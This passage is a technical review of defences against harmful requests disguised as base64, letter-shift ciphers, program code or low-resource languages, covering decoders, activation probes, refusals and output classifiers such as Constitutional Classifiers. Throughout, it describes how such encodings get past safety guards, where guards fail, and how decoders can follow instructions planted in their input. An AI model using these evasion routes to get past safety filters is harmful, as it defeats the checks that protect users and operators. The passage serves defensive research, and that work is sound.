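Decoding failed most clearly on requests wrapped in program code. The five guards blocked 97% of the harmful requests in plain text and 43% of the same requests inside code, a decode gap of 54 points. After decoding, they blocked only 18 to 27%, which widened the gap to at least 70 points. The decoder tended to describe what the program did and leave out the request inside it.

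Decoding lowered Llama Guard 3's block rate the most, from 94% of the requests in raw code to 21%. The filter was partly reacting to the code itself, since it also blocked 61% of harmless requests in code, compared with 10% in plain text. WildGuard hardly changed, blocking 28% before decoding and 27% after. The team at first believed that decoding removed a signal for WildGuard too, but withdrew that explanation after correcting an error in how it produced the test prompts.

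The second check exists for such cases. For a text prompt, it gives the guard the same input it would have received without a decoder, so the check can restore what decoding destroyed, as it did for Llama Guard 3. It can't help with an encoding that neither the decoder nor the guard can read.

The next table shows the combined effect with Qwen2.5-VL. A harmful request counts as answered if the target model gave a harmful answer to any of its eleven forms, which is close to a worst-case measure of coverage.

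| Defence | Harmful requests answered (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 26 |
| WildGuard alone | 77 | 48 |
| WildGuard with decoding | 68 | 62 |
| WildGuard with decoding and second check | 43 | 83 |
| Llama Guard 3 alone | 66 | 29 |
| Llama Guard 3 with decoding | 78 | 33 |
| Llama Guard 3 with decoding and second check | 49 | 36 |

The rate of harmful answers can vary by up to ten percentage points between runs, but the second check lowered it for all five guards with both target models. It also raised refusals of harmless requests every time. Requiring both verdicts to be "unsafe" before blocking is not a compromise, because it can only remove blocks that the verdict on the decoded text would have triggered. None of the 30 combinations of guard, target model and defence kept harmful answers to 40% or less while refusing fewer than 70% of these harmless but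 suspicious-looking prompts.

Both target models are small and well behind the current frontier. As decoders they preserved the specific request in only 19% and 13% of the text encodings on average, so the levels in the table are weak evidence of how a filter with a strong decoder would perform. A strong model could still leave the harmful part of a prompt out of its summary. An operator can reduce that risk by asking the decoder for the full decoded text instead of a summary, though this takes longer.

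### DecipherGuard

A filter that decodes its input may still need a list of the encodings and languages to check for. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter developed with the toll-road company Transurban for its customer-service chatbot. Its deciphering layer tries base64, then checks whether the text is in Zulu. If it is, the layer translates it. Otherwise, the layer tries each letter shift in turn until a language detector reports English. A version of Llama Guard 3 with extra training then judges the result. The detector recognises 75 languages, but the prototype translates only Zulu.

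| Form of the harmful request | Llama Guard 3 blocked (%) | DecipherGuard blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.6 | 98.7 |
| Letter shift | 4.8 | 84.9 |
| Zulu | 32.7 | 76.3 |

The test also included seven kinds of disguise that the layer doesn't undo. Across all ten kinds, ordinary Llama Guard 3 blocked 57.7%. Adding only the deciphering layer raised this to 76.2%, adding only the extra training raised it to 92.3%, and adding both raised it to 94.1%.

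If the deciphering layer affected only the three forms it targets, these totals imply that the guard with that layer alone blocked about 75% of prompts in those forms. That is not far below the 82% it blocked in plain English, as expected from a working decoder. The training result is more suspicious. Even if the retrained guard blocked everything in the other seven groups, it must have blocked at least 74% of the base64, shifted and Zulu prompts without a decoder.

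It probably learned to block them by their appearance, because the extra training used only harmful prompts, in the same ten forms as the test. The 1.1% false alarm rate comes from 2,000 harmless prompts in plain English, so it doesn't show what happens to a customer who writes in Zulu. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure false alarms on harmless encoded or foreign-language text, the extra running time, or performance on other encodings.

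### Translating before judging

For natural languages, decoding means translation. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) translates prompts from more than 100 languages into English before classifying them. *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) describes this process in the most detail. One module identifies the language, a translation model translates any non-English text into English, and a three-billion-parameter guard model writes a short assessment and a verdict. If a prompt mixes languages, the system translates it piece by piece.

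The guard's accuracy was 97.2% in English and 70.4% across 132 languages. The team had translated the same 500 test items into every language, so most of the loss must have come from translation. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures. Their translator started from a model built for about 50 languages. After further training, it scored 39.7 in those languages and 19.1 in the new ones on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

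The chain also had problems with some widely spoken languages. In French, it scored 70.4%, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scored 87.2% by classifying the French text directly. The chain also scored lower than Llama Guard 3 in Spanish and Italian, but higher in German, Hindi, Portuguese and Thai. On 100 prompts that mixed languages such as Nepali, Maithili and Arabic, the chain scored 83% and Llama Guard 3 scored 62%. An operator should therefore test each language separately and translate only those in which translation beats direct classification.

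A fluent translation can still change whether a guard blocks the input. The instructions for translation raters in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) include an example of lost meaning in which a question about how to "hotwire a car" becomes one about how to "start a car". The translated question is grammatical and on topic, but it contains nothing a guard should block.

Newer models translate much better than X-Guard's translator, though not perfectly. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), small models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series translated 296 harmful requests from English. In a strict audit, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated meaning and intent as fully preserved in 96.6% of the Haitian Creole versions, 91.2% of the Swahili, 88.5% of the Lao and 74.0% of the Igbo. A guard would translate into English, which is usually easier for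 a model, so it would probably lose less.

### Time, errors and instructions in the input

Adding the decoder to a guard in *Blind, Not Weak* multiplied the number of calls to the target model by 2.2 and the total time by 1.9. The second check brought the time to 2.2 times that of the guard alone. Those decoders wrote only a sentence or two. At 100 tokens a second, a 50-token summary takes half a second, five times the limit the Uber team set for its guard. A decoded document of 2,000 tokens would take 20 seconds. The target model can start on its answer in the meantime if the system withholds it until the verdict arrives, but an agent shouldn't send an email or make a payment before then.

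Small errors at each step also compound. If transcription preserves 95% of harmful requests, decoding preserves 90% of those, and the guard catches 95% of the requests that reach it, the whole chain catches 81%. It catches fewer if one hard input tends to defeat several steps.

Decoding can also lead a filter to block harmless text, because a decoder may find a message where there is none. Shifting "cheer" by seven letters gives "jolly", so even a correct search through the shifts can return two English readings of one short word. Language models sometimes invent a plausible sentence when they can't decode a string. After Qwen2.5-VL tried to decode harmful base64 prompts, WildGuard blocked 19% of them, although a separate check found that Qwen had recovered none of the requests. WildGuard was evidently reacting to something other than the content, and it might well have blocked harmless base64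 too. A decoder should be able to report that it failed, so that the guard doesn't classify a guess.

Some models also refuse to restate harmful text. While preparing its test prompts, the team found that GPT-4.1 mini declined to translate 26 of 100 harmful requests into classical Chinese. If a decoder refuses in the same way and the system passes its polite refusal to the guard, the guard will probably return "safe". This is avoidable, as Llama 3.3 70B, a larger decoder, restated all 40 harmful prompts in a trial by the team.

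A decoder may also follow instructions in the text it decodes instead of the operator's, and so give the guard a misleading restatement. The prompt in *Blind, Not Weak* tells the decoder to do nothing but restate the text, but a prompt can't guarantee that a model will comply. The operator can limit the harm by denying the decoder access to private data and outside services, running any decoding program in isolation, and using the output only for classification. The second check helps if the misleading instructions are in plain language, because the guard then reads them directly. The whole design remains vulnerable to attackers who can learn from failed attempts. An automated attacker of this kind got harmful answers to 38% of its requests with decoding in place, compared with 7% for one that couldn't learn.

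### Coverage when the target model improves

With a decoder, coverage is roughly the share of readable encodings that the decoder can restore, multiplied by the share of restored prompts that the guard judges correctly. In this example, the invented target model reads 20 encodings, a number that doubles each year, and the guard judges about 95% of restored prompts correctly. The table compares three ways of maintaining the decoder.

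| Year | Readable encodings | Decoder as fluent as the target | Decoder always a year behind | Decoder frozen in year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 95% | 48% | 95% |
| 1 | 40 | 95% | 48% | 48% |
| 2 | 80 | 95% | 48% | 24% |
| 3 | 160 | 95% | 48% | 12% |

The frozen decoder loses coverage as fast as an unchanged list. Measured by *G*, it loses 86 points per unit of target capability in the first year. The decoder that stays a year behind has a *G* of zero, but few operators would accept its level of coverage.

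A decoder meets the definition of graceful degradation only if it improves without separate maintenance. Using the target model as its own decoder achieves this, because installing a new target also installs a new decoder. For example, neither target model in *Blind, Not Weak* could decode base64, but this did little harm because they also almost never gave harmful answers to base64 prompts. A later version that learned base64 could use that ability both to answer such prompts and to decode them for the classifier.

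Both models restated the request correctly in only 3 to 4% of the prompts wrapped in code, yet Qwen2.5-VL often acted on these prompts without a guard. A model can evidently carry out a request that it fails to restate when asked. Fluency tests for a decoder should therefore use the exact prompt and output length of the deployed filter.

A larger decoder didn't reliably help either. When the team replaced the 7-billion-parameter decoder with Llama 3.3 70B, harmful answers to image prompts fell from 25% to 5% with one guard and from 7% to 3% with another. For text encodings, they rose from 14% to 25% with the first guard and from 9% to 16% with the second. The test left out two of the eleven forms, including code, and the overall changes could be due to chance. Still, the results are a reason to measure how faithfully a new decoder restores text rather than assume a more capable model does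 it better.

The decoder also needs the same tools as the target model and about as much time. Otherwise it will be less fluent than the target, even if both are the same model. The theoretical limit on filters that are much faster than the model applies to the decoder and classifier combined.

### A decoder one generation behind

Operators will be tempted to use an older or smaller model as the decoder because it costs less. In 2024, this would have failed badly on ciphers such as Atbash, which GPT-4o could barely read but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released weeks later, could mostly read. The gap between older and newer models should be much smaller today for any cipher with a stated rule, provided the older model can run code, but it will be larger for ciphers that take hours of work to break.

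Low-resource languages are the greater concern because no program can supply vocabulary that the decoder lacks. Using the small Haiku 5.5 as the decoder for Claude Fable 5.2 would lose roughly a sixth of what the target model understands in Yoruba, by the earlier estimates, and using Haiku 4.5 would lose nearly two-thirds. Sonnet 4.6, a larger model from early 2026, is estimated to do slightly worse than Haiku 5.5, so a newer small model can be a better decoder than an older large one.

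In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) found a similar pattern in guards that approve or block an agent's next action. They translated only the user's request into five languages and left the rest of the record in English. Of the 19 guards, only some with fewer than 10 billion parameters missed significantly more attacks, with the largest loss, 7.4 points, in Amharic. Several guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters blocked more harmless actions instead. The frontier models hardly changed, although only one of them was tested in Swahili and Amharic.

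This was an easy test of reading, because the rest of the record often revealed the answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the same verdicts even when the researchers removed the request. A decoder has only the prompt to work from, so a small one would probably lose more accuracy. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest translating the request before the guard reads it, but they haven't tested this.

An outdated decoder will do well on most existing tests because it fails on the encodings and languages that the target model has only just learned. Before an upgrade, the operator should give the decoder and the new target model the same harmless test texts, including many that the old target model couldn't read. Any text that the new target model can read but the decoder can't shows a gap in coverage.

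## Using the model's own reading of the input

A decoder has to write out the decoded request before a guard can check it, which takes time and can lose the harmful part. A probe, like those Zhang and colleagues used to audit guards, can skip this step by using the target model's activations directly. If the model has understood the prompt, its activations contain the meaning in some form, so in principle a probe can use that meaning regardless of the encoding or language.

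### How OmniGuard works

Verma and colleagues built OmniGuard on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They found the layer where a sentence and its translations produce the most similar activations, then trained a classifier on that layer.

To find the layer, they ran 997 English sentences through the model, along with versions in the 72 other languages and ciphers from their comparison of guards. At each layer, they averaged the activations over all the tokens in a sentence, which gives one list of numbers per sentence. They compared lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. A layer's Universality Score, or U-Score, is the average similarity between English sentences and their own translations, minus the average similarity between English sentences and translations of other sentences:

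*U* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ cos(*E*(*e*ᵢ), *E*(*l*ᵢ)) − (1/(*N*(*N* − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos(*E*(*e*ᵢ), *E*(*l*ⱼ))

Here *e*ᵢ is an English sentence, *l*ᵢ is its translation, *E* gives the averaged activations and *N* is the number of sentences. With 997 sentences, the first average covers 997 pairs and the second covers 993,012.

The subtraction is necessary because some layers give all text similar activations. Suppose that at some layer, "The museum opens at ten" has a similarity of 0.90 to its French translation and 0.88 to an unrelated French sentence. The difference is only 0.02, so the layer's activations barely reflect the meaning. Similarities of 0.80 and 0.30 would indicate that they reflect it much more strongly, even though 0.80 is lower than 0.90.

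For natural languages, the U-Score peaked at layer 57 of 81. It was much lower for ciphers, which suggests that Llama 3.3 recovered little of their meaning.

The classifier is a small neural network that takes the activations from layer 57 of Llama 3.3 as input and leaves the model itself unchanged. To make the training data, the team rewrote 2,800 English prompts, half of them harmful, in 37 of the 73 languages and ciphers. They kept the other 36 for testing. On four tests of toxic language, the classifier averaged 73% with layer 57, 64% with layer 10 and 59% with the last layer.

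### OmniGuard's results

OmniGuard averaged 86% accuracy in the 53 natural languages and 73% in the 20 ciphers. Its accuracy fell by less than three points from high-resource to low-resource languages. PolyGuard did better than OmniGuard in high-resource languages but fell by 15 points in low-resource ones.

A filter that flagged everything would also score about 86% on these mostly harmful prompts, so the two benchmarks that are half harmless are more informative. Across all languages and ciphers, OmniGuard scored 77% and 75% on those two, compared with 50% for flagging everything, so it distinguishes harmful from harmless text. On the five benchmarks with only harmful prompts, it caught about 88%. If it caught the same share of the harmful text in the mixed benchmarks, it wrongly flagged about 37% of the harmless text, which is far too much for most products.

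The cipher result is the least certain. A filter could score 73% by flagging 82% of all ciphered text at random. This is less likely because OmniGuard's training data was balanced, which would not have pushed a classifier towards "harmful" if it couldn't tell harmful ciphered text from benign. Only false alarm rates for each cipher could show whether it happened.

OmniGuard scored 82% on the 36 languages and ciphers left out of its training. A version of PolyGuard retrained on the same 37 languages and ciphers as OmniGuard scored 75%. The 36 consist of 24 natural languages, including Amharic, Lao and Zulu, and 12 ciphers. The ciphers are an easier test, because eight of them are letter shifts and the training data already included six other shifts.

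The team built a second version on Molmo-7B, a model that reads images. This version caught almost every harmful request shown as rotated or mirrored text, but only 0.4% of those shown in base64. The paper doesn't report whether Molmo can read base64 in images. If it can't, it couldn't have acted on those requests, and the misses don't reduce coverage.

OmniGuard's main practical advantage is its speed. It classified a benchmark of 520 prompts in 0.04 seconds, compared with 4.85 seconds for the fastest separate guard and 87 seconds for Llama Guard 3. These times exclude the target model's own processing of the prompts, which is needed anyway to generate a response but is wasted when the probe blocks a prompt.

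### Does detection improve with the model's reading?

Verma and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 judge whether sentences in each language and cipher were positive or negative. OmniGuard generally did better in the languages and ciphers where Llama 3.3 did better. This correlation is the main evidence that a probe degrades gracefully, because it suggests that when a model learns to read a new language, harmful prompts in that language also become easier to detect.

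The evidence is indirect because it compares languages within one model rather than successive models. Natural languages scored higher than ciphers on both measures, and that difference alone could produce much of the correlation. OmniGuard also did fairly well in some cases where Llama 3.3's judgements were close to chance. Its probe may have picked up meaning that the model couldn't use in its judgements, or it may have reacted to the text's appearance.

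A direct test would be to train the same kind of probe on an older and a newer model and compare the probes on encodings that only the newer model can read.

### Models that learned a cipher

He, Sel and colleagues (2026) came closest to such a test in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They trained probes on ordinary models, then taught the models new ciphers through further training. Before the models learned a cipher, the probes performed near chance on text in it. Afterwards, the same probes reached ranking scores of up to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance.

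Coverage rose without any change to the defence. The enciphered text looked the same before and after the further training, so the probes evidently benefited from the model's new ability to read it. But some further training leaves a model's internal layout nearly unchanged, and a new generation's layout differs more, so the gain may not carry over.

There is also some direct evidence that models represent encoded text by its meaning. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) examined a model that reasons in encoded text. The model's middle-layer activations most closely resembled those for a particular person or US state where the encoded text mentioned that person or state.

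Youstra and colleagues, in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), tested probes on models that customers had trained further, some of them on ciphers. Probes trained on several such models detected over 99% of harmful enciphered prompts, including prompts in kinds of cipher the probes had not been trained on. Probes trained only on plain text transferred poorly, which seems to contradict He and colleagues' result. The results may differ because Youstra and colleagues used a single layer at the last token of the prompt, whereas He and colleagues combined many layers and tokens.

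The 99% is also less impressive than it looks, because a probe that recognised only the presence of a cipher could have done as well. All the enciphered test prompts were harmful, and the harmless ones came from models that had learned no cipher.

### SIREN and other recent probes

*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIREN, which draws on every layer instead of picking one. It first trains a simple probe on each layer, with a penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights towards zero. The activations that keep large weights are the layer's "safety neurons". SIREN then gives more influence to layers whose probes did well and feeds the selected activations from all layers into a small neural network.

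SIREN had a higher average F1 score across seven benchmarks than each of four guards built from the same underlying models. The margins ranged from 3 points (86.7 against 83.4 for a Qwen3Guard model) to 15 points. SIREN had an advantage because it was trained on those benchmarks' training data, but it also scored higher on a benchmark of reasoning text that it hadn't been trained on.

The SIREN study includes no encoded text, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Its results also don't show that probes improve with the model. SIREN averaged 85.6 on a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 86.3 on one with 8 billion, probably because even the smallest model can read most of the plain text in these benchmarks. An operator could therefore run SIREN with little compute on a small separate model, but it would then be limited to what the small model can read. SIREN has to run on the target model to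 keep up with what that model can read.

Using the model's own reading of the input requires access to its activations. The model's developer has this access, but a company that uses a closed model through an API doesn't. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes for Google's closed models, but most published tests use small open models. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), for instance, reports F1 scores between 83 and 99 on three benchmarks, all with Llama 3.1 8B.

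### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

A probe can look better than it is if the harmless test prompts are too easy. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes on English prompts and tested them in nine other languages. One test used ordinary, obviously harmless instructions, and the other used XSTest, a benchmark with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. The table gives ranking scores for some languages in Qwen2.5 7B.

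| Language | Obviously harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that sound harmful |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spanish | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

In Amharic, the probe's score fell from near perfect to little better than chance. A second model showed almost the same pattern. Poor machine translation probably explains part of the drop in Amharic, which had the worst translations. But it can't explain all the differences between languages, because the Telugu and Vietnamese translations were about equally good, yet the score fell by 0.21 in Telugu and only 0.02 in Vietnamese.

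These probes were trained only on English, so OmniGuard, which was trained on 29 natural languages, might lose less performance. But some of its results may come from comparing harmful and harmless texts that were easy to tell apart. A version of OmniGuard trained only on English scored about 50% on requests hidden in program code, then close to 100% after fewer than five examples. The harmful texts in that test were instructions and the harmless ones came from a collection of online comments, so the classifier may have learned only to distinguish instructions from comments.

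### Refitting the probe for a new model

An operator can't move a probe to an unrelated model, because each model arranges its activations differently. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compared probes for harmful answers from four model families and found their weights almost completely unrelated. Even within a family, probes made for the chat models did much worse on the same models before chat training. The ranking score fell from 0.94 to 0.72 for Mistral and from 1.00 to 0.70 for Llama.

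Some closely related models can share a probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied probes from four base models to versions of those models that developers had trained further on a stronger model's output. The probes still worked but raised more false alarms, flagging 38 to 68% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, compared with 29 to 42% on the base models.

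Thresholds also need checking on new material. In the same study, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one benchmark caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in another.

When an operator installs a new model, a probe stops working until somebody refits it. Refitting takes little compute, since training SIREN for a model with four billion parameters took six hours on one graphics processor. The operator can reuse the old labelled prompts and doesn't have to know which encodings the new model has learned to read. Updating a list of encodings does require knowing that. An outdated list also keeps running without any sign of trouble, while an outdated probe often can't run at all, because the new model produces a different number of activations.

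Verma's team tested only one text model. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) refitted OmniGuard to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained it on high-resource languages, then gave it a few examples in each low-resource language. The examples improved it, but a much simpler classifier did about as well or better.

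### The model's own refusals

The simplest way to use the model's reading is to rely on the model to refuse. Most safety training is in English, but if the model represents a request in Yoruba almost the same way as its English version, the training should apply to both. On this argument, refusals should become more reliable in a language as the model becomes more fluent in it. The mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described is a reason to doubt this.

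Aziz and colleagues measured refusals in 23 languages. Averaged over the three models, the share of harmful requests refused fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 78.9% in medium-resource and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The drop fits the argument, but languages with little training text also have little safety data, so fluency may not be the cause of it. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused, with the percentage of harmless requests refused in brackets.

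| Language | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 23 (9) | 86 (1) | 39 (1) |
| Amharic | 4 (5) | 73 (14) | 10 (7) |
| Yoruba | 44 (40) | 67 (30) | 21 (10) |

Qwen refused 44% of harmful requests in Yoruba, but this is hardly a sign of safety, because it also refused 40% of harmless ones. The differences between models don't fit the argument well either. Llama answered more multiple-choice questions correctly in Swahili than Gemma (34.5% against 28.9%) but refused less than half as many harmful requests. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they measure fluency poorly, but they give no reason to think that Gemma refused more because it read Swahili better.

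Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models often recognise harm in low-resource languages without acting on it. A probe built from ten high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages. However, all the harm scores were lower, so fewer prompts reached the level at which the model refuses. This would be a policy failure inside the target model.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) were more pessimistic in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They took the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless English prompts and measured how much of it remained in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In most cases less than 10% remained. The main exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Some of the figures were negative, meaning that harmful prompts scored slightly lower than harmless ones. This conflicts with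 the results of Aziz and colleagues, whereas a small positive difference might not, because it can still be enough for a probe.

The easy test prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Aziz and colleagues used clearly harmless prompts, and Balani and Panda's English probes also looked nearly perfect on prompts of that kind. Earlier claims of a universal refusal signal were based on limited data too. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) notes that the study that made the claim included only one clearly low-resource language, Yoruba.

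None of these studies compares successive generations of a model or includes a frontier model, so they can't show whether refusals improve as models become more fluent. An operator can check by giving each new model the same harmful and harmless requests in plain English and in every encoding it can read. If the gap in refusals between English and the encodings shrinks, safety training is keeping up with the model's fluency.

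### Trusting the model being guarded

Relying on refusals means trusting the model that the guard is meant to check. If the model wrongly accepts a request, nothing else blocks it. The risk is greater when customers can fine-tune the model. Youstra's team had fine-tuned models judge their own inputs and classed this as untrusted monitoring, because a customer could choose training data that makes the model judge inputs badly.

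A probe uses the model's reading of the input but classifies the request separately, so it can block one that the model would have answered. Aziz and colleagues used their classifier to strengthen the model's own tendency to refuse, which raised refusals of harmful requests in low-resource languages from 44% to 67%. In two-thirds of Qwen's remaining failures, the classifier had correctly flagged the request but the model answered anyway. Blocking every request the classifier flagged would have stopped those failures.

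A probe still depends somewhat on the model, because further training can change the activations it reads. Youstra's team found that they could read harmfulness along at least 100 independent directions in the activations, and warned that any single probe might miss content represented along a different direction.

### Where and when to read

Many probes read only the last token of the prompt, after the model has processed everything before it. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) supports this choice for ordinary prompts. Probes on the first token of a reasoning model's reasoning predicted whether the model would refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76 to 88%. The signal was weak over most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end.

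But the last token can also lose information. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested last-token probes on three models. They caught about 95% of plain harmful requests, but only 64 to 87% of the same requests inside longer, misleading text. Wherever Doda could locate the original request in a missed prompt, the same probe gave a high score at that point. But flagging a prompt whenever any token scored high also flagged every harmless prompt in XSTest. A model of how activations change over the prompt caught 97 to 98%, with false alarms on 6 to 15% of the XSTest prompts.

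A model may recognise common base64 as it reads the prompt, but it may need several steps of reasoning, or a program, to undo an unfamiliar cipher. In that case, the model hasn't decoded anything by the end of the prompt, so even a perfect probe would find no harmful content there. The probe has to keep running while the model reasons, and it has to cover any decoded text that a program returns.

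Averaging over everything the model has read so far, as SIREN does when it monitors text during generation, could hide a short request. If the model decodes a 30-token request within 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the request makes up only 0.3% of the average. Judging every token separately causes false alarms. If errors were independent, a probe that misfires on one token in 100,000 would wrongly stop about 10% of harmless 10,000-token exchanges.

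He and colleagues offer a compromise, a probe that averages its scores over windows of 16 tokens. During training, it classifies each exchange by its eight highest-scoring windows, so that one alarming word isn't enough to flag an exchange. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes of this kind. The exchanges concerned chemical and biological weapons, where harmless scientific questions share many words with harmful ones.

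## Checking outputs, limiting actions and refusing unreadable input

A guard that checks the model's answer may not need to read the prompt. If someone asks in base64 when the museum opens and the model replies "At ten", any guard that reads English can check the reply. The same is true of a harmful answer in plain language, because it has to contain the facts or instructions the user wanted.

*Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tested GPT-4o on deciphering harmless texts and harmful instructions, with Llama Guard checking either the enciphered prompt or the deciphered answer. The table gives the percentage of texts, enciphered by shifting each letter three places, that came out exactly right.

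| Position of Llama Guard | Harmless texts | Harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 90 | 76 |
| Before the model | 88 | 73 |
| After the model | 91 | 7 |

The guard made almost no difference when applied to the prompt, but when applied to the answer it stopped most of the harmful text and hardly any of the harmless text. Maskey and colleagues count many of these blocks as over-refusal, because deciphering a harmful request is not the same as carrying it out. That is a fair objection to the policy, but the answers were at least in a form the guard could interpret.

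### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented output filters are Anthropic's. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and block, to train one classifier for prompts and another for answers. For chemical weapons, the list allows explaining the properties of household chemicals and blocks advice on acquiring restricted ones. A language model without safety training writes prompts and answers for every item, and other programs translate, paraphrase or otherwise rewrite them. The team trains both classifiers on the results. To change the policy, the team edits the list and generates new data.

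After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. In a check on 10,000 answers to adversarial prompts, harmful information appeared before the cut-off in 1.17% of cases.

The first version was far too strict, refusing about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version, built on the small Claude 3.5 Haiku, blocked more than 95% of adversarial prompts about chemical weapons sent to a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused 14% on its own. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

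This test comes close to measuring coverage. The prompts included ciphers and translations, and the team kept only prompts that got a harmful answer from a model without safety training, which mostly excluded encodings the model couldn't read. The team also held back some kinds of rewriting from the training data. The output classifier did better on those than on the familiar ones, although classifiers usually do worse on new material.

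Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. A new way of rewriting the prompt doesn't necessarily make the answer unfamiliar, so the output classifier was still checking familiar kinds of text. The unusual prompts also tended to make the model give bad answers, which may have looked suspicious. A defender can rely on the first reason as models improve, but not the second, because a better model will answer such prompts more fluently.

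### When the answer is encoded

An output filter loses its advantage if the model encodes the answer too. The filter can undo base64 without seeing the prompt, but if the user has supplied a private table of letters and numbers, the answer is a row of digits that means nothing without the table. Sharma's team expected this and trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a coded exchange, so the defense depends again on reading the prompt.

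Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the two separate classifiers could still miss such exchanges. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt, then judges the answer alongside it as the model writes. This classifier can use a rule in the prompt to interpret the answer if it is capable enough to apply the rule.

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair, so the team looked for ways to use less. In the final system, a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's own activations checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. A weighted average of the two scores then determines whether those exchanges are blocked. In the table, which compares four systems, a serious weakness is an attack method that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each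 with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Compute (first system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Adversarial queries tried | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
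| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Compute falls about fortyfold between the second row and the last. If the first system used roughly a quarter as much compute as the model itself, as the 2025 version did, the last one uses about 1%. The gain in safety is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up about four weaknesses, and the chance of finding one or none would still be more than one in ten. The drop in refusals is also smaller than it looks in the paper's introduction, which compares 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%. The team's rebuilt version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

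Anthropic rolled out the upgraded system in 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

Encoding an answer also makes it worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult four-option science questions. It normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 32.3% with one method of obscuring the exchange and 49% with another. Guessing alone gives about 25%, so the model kept only about 15% of its advantage over guessing with the first method and 49% with the second. For now, the model's weakness with encoding limits the harm an encoded answer can do, but that weakness will probably shrink with each generation.

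Output coverage therefore depends on which encodings the target model can *write*. Models can be much worse at writing an encoding than reading it, as Musawi and Lu found when they tested GPT-4o on letter shifts. Suppose a model can write five encodings and the output filter reads four of them. The next model, 0.55 units more capable, can write ten, but the filter still reads only the same four. If 80% of harmful answers are in plain language and the rest are spread evenly over the encodings, coverage falls from 96% to 88%, and *G* is about −15 points per unit, compared with −82 for the unchanged input list in the earlier example. But if adversaries always ask for an encoded answer, the output filter's coverage falls from 80% to 40%, and its *G* is −73, nearly as bad as the input list's.

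An operator can improve the output filter by giving it the prompt, the target model's tools and enough time to use them. The theorems on output filters rule out a guarantee only where harm is hard to recognise from the text.

### Training on the safety of the answer

OpenAI has applied a similar idea to training the model itself. Older safety training taught models to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how brittle this was. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a neutrally worded question about igniting a material used in fireworks but refused a blunter request for the same information.

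Safe-completion training rewards the answer instead. One grading model scores its safety from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

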